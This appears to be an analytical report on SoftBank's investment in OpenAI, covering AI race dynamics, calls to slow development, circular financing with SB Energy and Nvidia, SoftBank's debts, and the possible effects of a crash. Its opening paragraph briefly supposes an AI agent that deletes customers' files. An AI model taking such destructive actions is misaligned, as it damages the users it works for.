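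A commenter in a 2017 LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all in the real world. This is a good objection to treating every precaution as a competitive disadvantage, since customers will not keep paying for an AI agent that deletes their files. They are much less likely to notice whether a laboratory spent an extra three months checking for rare or hidden faults, so the race model fits that kind of precaution better. The race model also assumes one race with one winner, whereas laboratories today release new AI systems every few months, and several of these laboratories make money.

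### Did rivals respond to SoftBank?

SoftBank's money intensified the race only if it made other laboratories hurry. Anthropic is a useful test case because it competes directly with OpenAI and has also expanded very quickly.

Much of that expansion has causes other than SoftBank's investment. Todd found that frontier companies' revenue has been growing very quickly, and a company whose sales grow that fast needs many more chips, whoever invests in its competitors. The investment by Amazon, Anthropic's largest backer, is also hard to explain as a response to SoftBank, because Amazon is investing heavily in OpenAI too. It looks more like a cloud company trying to supply every large laboratory than like one side of a race.

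Microsoft had already set its data-centre budget for the year when SoftBank and its partners announced Stargate. DeepSeek's models, which had no connection to SoftBank, put pressure on American laboratories in the same month.

SoftBank may still have added to the race by making resources scarcer. When OpenAI signs leases for sites that will not be complete until 2032, its rivals have reason to reserve chips, land and grid connections before OpenAI takes them. Measuring this effect would require finding rivals that, soon after SoftBank made its commitments, spent more than their own sales and earlier plans explain. All the large laboratories were expanding throughout 2025 and 2026, so timing alone cannot show whether SoftBank caused the extra spending. Most plausibly, SoftBank added to a race that customer demand and other investors were already driving.

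### SoftBank's condition

The clearest evidence that SoftBank used its money to influence OpenAI is a term in the 2025 deal. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out two payments, including the co-investors' share. The first, of $10 billion, was due in April. The second, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise it would be $10 billion, so half of the potential $40 billion depended on the recapitalization.

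SoftBank's condition concerned OpenAI's economic waterfall, the order in which a company's owners share its profits. Press coverage usually simplified this condition. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank approves remaining US$22bil of OpenAI investment* (2025), for example, described it as a move to a for-profit structure, but the subsidiary SoftBank was investing in already operated for profit, under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

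Mowshowitz had attacked the planned restructuring on these grounds in January 2025. He argued that investors' valuation of OpenAI, then about $170 billion, covered only the part they could own. The nonprofit owned the "dramatic upside", meaning the profits OpenAI would make if it succeeded on the scale it hoped for, and he thought this was most of OpenAI's value. He called the conversion a contender for the largest theft in history. His complaint was about ownership, but it also bears on safety. A nonprofit entitled to most of the future profits can delay a product for the sake of its mission, while shareholders with the same claim lose money by waiting.

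Mowshowitz wrote this two months before SoftBank signed its agreement, so SoftBank did not start the restructuring. But the agreement made $20 billion depend on OpenAI completing the restructuring by a deadline, which OpenAI met.

OpenAI kept its formal mission. SoftBank describes the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, as a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the OpenAI Foundation, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its stated purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The law therefore allows them to put safety ahead of profit but does not require it in any particular case.

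SoftBank was willing to use its money to change how OpenAI was organised, and it succeeded. The published terms do not require OpenAI to release models sooner or test them less. SoftBank's bargaining power has probably fallen since then, because it supplied a much smaller share of the 2026 round than of the 2025 deal. It owns about 13% of the shares, so it cannot outvote the other owners alone.

### Can a chief executive slow down?

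In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies, including his own, to slow their work, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). One of Anthropic's leading researchers had recently resigned, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

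Investors disliked the idea of a slowdown, especially SoftBank's shareholders. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the weekend's statements, according to Stanciuc's *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (2026). Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) linked the fall to the calls for a slowdown. The reaction gives Son a strong financial reason to want OpenAI to keep moving fast, but it does not show that he has pressed Altman to do so. Lenders seem to have been less nervous. Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report that SoftBank had raised $11.87 billion in loans for OpenAI, more than the $10 billion it was seeking.

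Other investors also had a lot to lose. Optimism about AI had been the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated his call for slower development the day after the sell-off, at a conference in San Francisco where Nvidia's chief executive argued the opposite: "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia would sell fewer chips to laboratories in a slowdown, and it is backing part of OpenAI's Ohio lease.

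Altman supported a slowdown less than three weeks before SoftBank's last $10 billion was due, which suggests that investors cannot control chief executives. SoftBank still paid on time, but it had already signed the contract, so the payment is little evidence of how it would treat OpenAI in a future funding round.

Supporting a slowdown is also much easier than carrying one out. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds in its headline that nobody seems willing to slow the race. EconoTimes suggested that the companies might be presenting a strategic retreat as caution.

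Investors are only one obstacle to a slowdown. Amodei addressed his call to the whole industry, as one would expect if he fears that rivals will overtake any company that slows down alone. A joint slowdown has legal risks in the United States, where competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. It would also be hard to extend abroad. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. TechRadar reported that China had called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic".

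In his 2023 essay, Altman suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used to create new models. Such a limit would be more expensive for OpenAI to accept once SoftBank's large data centre campuses open, because OpenAI will then owe rent whether or not it is training larger models. It could still use the computers to serve existing models, but it would need enough customers to use the capacity.

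## Is the financing circular, and what would happen if it failed?

SoftBank stands to gain in two ways from OpenAI's promise to rent from SB Energy. It controls SB Energy, which would collect the rent, and it owns about 13% of OpenAI, whose shares should be worth more if it has the computers to grow. Critics call deals like this circular financing, in which companies fund, supply and buy from one another, so that the same money or promise supports several balance sheets. The description fits, though so far the arrangement consists much more of promises than of cash.

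### The loop

SoftBank paid OpenAI for shares, and the two companies then put $500 million each into SB Energy. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to rent the Milam County campus. In August it signed 17 leases for the Ohio campus, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026). These agreements make up nearly all of SB Energy's $430 billion data-centre backlog. SB Energy relies mainly on this backlog to persuade investors and lenders to pay for construction.

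In return, SB Energy gave its tenant, OpenAI, about 4 million warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment* puts that price at $0.01, so OpenAI would get the shares almost free. About 1.73 million of the warrants vest when SB Energy lists on the stock exchange, and others vest if its market value reaches certain levels. SB Energy valued the warrants at $3.6 billion when it issued them in January and at $5.5 billion, or nearly $1,400 each, by 30 June.

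SB Energy granted the warrants to win OpenAI as the main tenant in Milam County, and it treats them as a discount on the rent. Once the leases begin, it will subtract the cost of the warrants from its reported rental income, a little each year, as w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026) explains. Until then, the more valuable SB Energy seems, the more it owes OpenAI on paper. A non-cash increase of $1.9 billion in the warrants' value accounts for more than half of SB Energy's $3.2 billion loss in the first half of 2026.

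SB Energy has also promised to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028. This purchase is too small to make OpenAI's sales look much healthier than they are, as purchases between business partners can. Even if SB Energy spent the $50 million in one year, that would be about 0.1% of OpenAI's current annual revenue.

Nvidia is the third company in the loop. It will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment at PORTS-Pike, according to a press release from SB Energy's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis (*Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, 2026). Nvidia has also committed $3 billion to SB Energy. Half is for shares at the listing price, and half is for a prepaid forward contract, in which Nvidia pays first and receives the shares later.

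SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) reported from the filing that Nvidia's largest commitment is a "residual value guarantee" of up to $105 billion on the first 4.25 GW of computing power in Ohio. Such a guarantor promises that a property will be worth at least an agreed amount at a later date and pays any shortfall. If the agreed amount were $105 billion and the property were worth only $65 billion, Nvidia would owe $40 billion. Lenders can therefore worry less about OpenAI leaving. Nvidia may extend the guarantee to the rest of the campus, and if it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor.

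The maximum is about $25 billion per gigawatt, half of what the Stargate partners expected a gigawatt to cost. Nvidia would most likely have to pay after demand for AI computing had collapsed, when it would also be selling fewer chips.

| Link | Size | Cash or promise? |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank buys OpenAI shares | $64.6 billion | Cash, all paid |
| SoftBank and OpenAI invest in SB Energy | $500 million each | Cash |
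| OpenAI rents SB Energy's campuses | Nearly all of a $430 billion backlog | Promise; rent starts as capacity opens |
| SB Energy gives OpenAI warrants | $5.5 billion in June 2026 | Rights to shares |
| SB Energy buys OpenAI's products | At least $50 million through 2028 | Promise |
| Nvidia invests in SB Energy | $3 billion | Half prepaid, half due at the listing |
| Nvidia guarantees property values in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Promise; cash only if values fall short |

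OpenAI's $500 million investment in SB Energy is less than 1% of what SoftBank has paid OpenAI. So the simplest charge of circularity, that SoftBank's money goes to OpenAI and comes straight back, is wrong for now, though it could become more accurate once the campuses open. SB Energy's backlog averages about $21 billion a year over the 20 years of the Ohio leases, which is more than 40% of OpenAI's current revenue.

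The charge of circularity is stronger when it concerns promises. When OpenAI signs a lease, SB Energy becomes more valuable, and so do SoftBank's holding in it and OpenAI's own warrants. The computers OpenAI expects to use also help justify its valuation, which supports SoftBank's profits and ability to borrow. Singh argues that this structure can be very powerful while everything is rising, but that if OpenAI weakened, the same links would spread trouble from one part of SoftBank to another.

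### SoftBank's borrowing

SoftBank bought its latest $30 billion of OpenAI shares with a bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a purchase until the borrower arranges longer-term funding. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks agreed to lend up to $40 billion, without collateral, until 25 March 2027 (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). SoftBank drew $30 billion. In September it announced that it would repay the last $25.9 billion on the 15th of that month, six months early (SoftBank Group, *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans*, 2026).

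SoftBank had been taking on other debts, so repaying early is not clearly a sign of strength. It had just secured a two-year, $11.87 billion loan from about 20 banks, and it had a separate $10 billion loan linked to its OpenAI shares, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). It was also considering selling $10 billion to $20 billion of junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade). By mid-September its bond sales and loans for the year came to about $37 billion. The new borrowing gave SoftBank more time but did not reduce its debt much.

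Banks were wary of SoftBank's request for a $10 billion loan backed by its OpenAI shares because the shares do not trade on an exchange, so nobody could be sure what they would sell for. In May SoftBank cut its request to as little as $6 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* that SoftBank went back to $10 billion in the summer and offered to guarantee the debt itself.

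Singh found that SoftBank has not formally pledged its OpenAI shares as collateral for the loan, though news reports often describe the loan as backed by them. The stated collateral is the borrower's cash account. If the OpenAI shares fall significantly in value, the lenders can require more cash in that account or early repayment. SoftBank would then need cash just as its largest investment was losing value, when selling shares or borrowing elsewhere would be hardest.

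At the end of September SoftBank had paid $54.6 billion for its OpenAI shares and valued them at $99.6 billion, a gain of $45 billion. The fall in price that would erase the gain is:

45 / 99.6 = about 45%

SoftBank then bought another $10 billion of shares at the 2026 round's price. Its stake cost $64.6 billion in total and is worth $109.6 billion at that price, so a fall of about 41% would now erase its gain. OpenAI would then be worth about $500 billion. The loan terms could cause trouble earlier, because they depend on how far the shares have fallen, whether or not SoftBank has lost money on them.

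OpenAI's most recent fundraising valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). OpenAI would have to lose about 60% of that value to wipe out SoftBank's gain. But OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering both its target valuation and the amount it sought, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

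SoftBank's defence is that it owns far more than it owes. In its August results it put its net assets at a record ¥72.3 trillion and its debt at 13% of the value of its holdings, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. If those holdings lost half their value, the debt would still be only 26% of what was left. But SoftBank cannot pay a bank with an unlisted stake, and its cash had fallen from ¥3.5 trillion to ¥2.3 trillion.

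SoftBank has also borrowed against its other large holdings. Analytics Insight's *SoftBank Returns to Profit in Q4 as OpenAI Valuation Boosts Investment Gains* lists a $20 billion loan, fully drawn by December 2025, against SoftBank's shares in Arm, and a ¥1.2 trillion loan against shares in its Japanese telecoms company. A general fall in AI stocks would probably lower the value of both Arm and OpenAI, so several lenders might ask for more collateral at once.

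### Signs of strain

SoftBank lost ¥1.115 trillion, about $7 billion, in the three months to September 2026. Analysts had expected a small profit, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). About $3.7 billion of the loss came from power equipment for American data centres. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply, and its requirements then changed.

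Most of this charge, ¥457.0 billion, was for advance payments that SoftBank cannot recover, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). The other ¥140.2 billion was for changing and settling contracts. SB Energy's losses on its warrants are mostly accounting losses, but here SoftBank had paid actual money. It lost more than seven times what it invested in SB Energy in January.

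Two stock market listings might have eased the pressure, but one has been delayed and the other may be. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026 while it dealt with safety concerns. But according to 董 in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*, reports of a delay until 2027 had appeared by the end of June. Safety may therefore not have been the only reason. SB Energy, which reportedly hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion, may also wait until next year.

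A listing would give SoftBank's lenders a market price for OpenAI and make it easier for SoftBank to sell some of its shares. It would also mean that bad news showed in the share price every day. The effect can be severe. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026) reports that SoftBank's own shares fell 15% on 25 November, to their lowest since July 2025, after a drop in Arm's shares.

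Credit investors have also become more worried about SoftBank. By 5 December, five-year insurance against a SoftBank default cost about 585 basis points, or about $585,000 a year for $10 million of debt. That was the highest price since August 2009, according to Faisal (2026), in *SoftBank's Credit Risk Hits Its Highest Since 2009 as OpenAI Growth Stalls*. In July, the rating agency S&P had kept SoftBank at BB+, one step below investment grade, and raised its outlook from negative to stable, according to Eastmoney's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). But S&P did so before the quarterly loss and before OpenAI's sales stalled. Insurance prices change much faster than ratings in response to news, though they can also move too far.

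### The case for a bubble, and the reply

OpenAI's promises support other companies' finances as well as SoftBank's. In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, and named OpenAI as a key credit risk. 董 reported that OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion of work Oracle's customers have contracted for. S&P now expects Oracle's annual capital spending to reach $95 billion by 2027, up from its earlier forecast of $60 billion, while much of the matching revenue is years away.

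*Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk. Kevin Koharki thought even the lower rating was generous. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026), he wrote that he did not object to giving companies time to prove their business models, but "the numbers must also make sense".

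OpenAI's spending commitments are hard to reconcile with its finances. It has reportedly committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread over three or four years, that is roughly $190 billion to $250 billion a year, four to five times its current annual revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI also made an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter. With quarterly revenue of about $12.5 billion, it is spending about two dollars for every dollar it earns.

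Defenders can reply that suppliers often finance their customers' purchases, as carmakers do for drivers and aircraft makers do for airlines. Such deals are sound if the customer can use the product well and pay for it. In this case the final demand comes from people and businesses outside the loop. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, and it told *Fortune* that its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Anthropic, which is outside SoftBank's loop, earns more than OpenAI and loses much less. It raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market listing ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

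This is good evidence against the claim that AI companies are only selling to one another, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI can afford what it has ordered. Internet use kept growing after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, but equipment makers that had lent to their customers still lost money because those customers had built too much too soon. OpenAI's revenue has barely moved for two months and is about 20% below its own target. Two months is a short time, and customers disliked its latest model, so better models might restore growth. But the leases and guarantees assume years of growth, which Anthropic could make harder to achieve by taking OpenAI's customers.

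### What would a crash do to AI development?

If SoftBank ran short of money, OpenAI would keep the $64.6 billion it has already received. SoftBank or its creditors might sell OpenAI shares, which would push their price down and make it harder for OpenAI to raise more. But OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion this year. At that rate it could last almost three years without new investors, though its compute bills will rise as more sites open.

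The unbuilt campuses are more vulnerable. PORTS-Pike still needs $4.2 billion of power lines and its gas plant, which a SoftBank affiliate is responsible for developing. Another developer might take over if SoftBank could not pay, but probably not quickly. A SoftBank crisis would therefore slow OpenAI's compute growth after 2028 more than it would reduce the compute OpenAI uses now.

A wider crash could slow the whole industry, since other laboratories and their suppliers also need investors and lenders. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a long slowdown in compute growth could delay some AI milestones by years. People who share Mowshowitz's fears would have reason to welcome the delay, but it might be shorter than the model predicts. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research, and that help would continue as long as Anthropic could pay for it.

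After a crash, richer companies could also take over computing capacity. S&P warned that if OpenAI failed, Oracle would have large amounts of idle capacity and no revenue to cover its costs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could fill their own spare data centres with internal work, though S&P expected OpenAI's failure to hurt their balance sheets badly too. Microsoft has already taken over one site next to a campus that OpenAI declined to expand. Anthropic, with $81 billion from its listing, could be another buyer.

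In that case AI development might slow only briefly before resuming under different owners, and the change could be dangerous. A crash could leave finished data centres idle, creating the compute overhang that Altman wanted to avoid, or lower the price of using them, creating the cheap compute that worried Lovely. A crash in 2027 would have a smaller effect than one in 2032, because most of SoftBank's planned capacity would not exist yet. By 2032 the Ohio campus alone might put 8 GW of computing capacity on the market.

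Fewer competitors might make the survivors more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster and has no information about capabilities, going from four teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to about 67%. That calculation leaves out the cheap computers the survivors might acquire, and the failed team's researchers and models, which would probably move to a rival.

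If OpenAI ran short of money, it might try to earn more from its existing models. It is expanding ChatGPT advertising, which now brings in about $3 billion a year, and preparing models for markets such as cybersecurity. Using more computers to serve customers would leave fewer for training larger models, which could slow frontier research. But a shortage of money would also give OpenAI a stronger reason to release products early and cut work that customers do not notice. Safety research is an obvious candidate, given OpenAI's record on its 20% promise.
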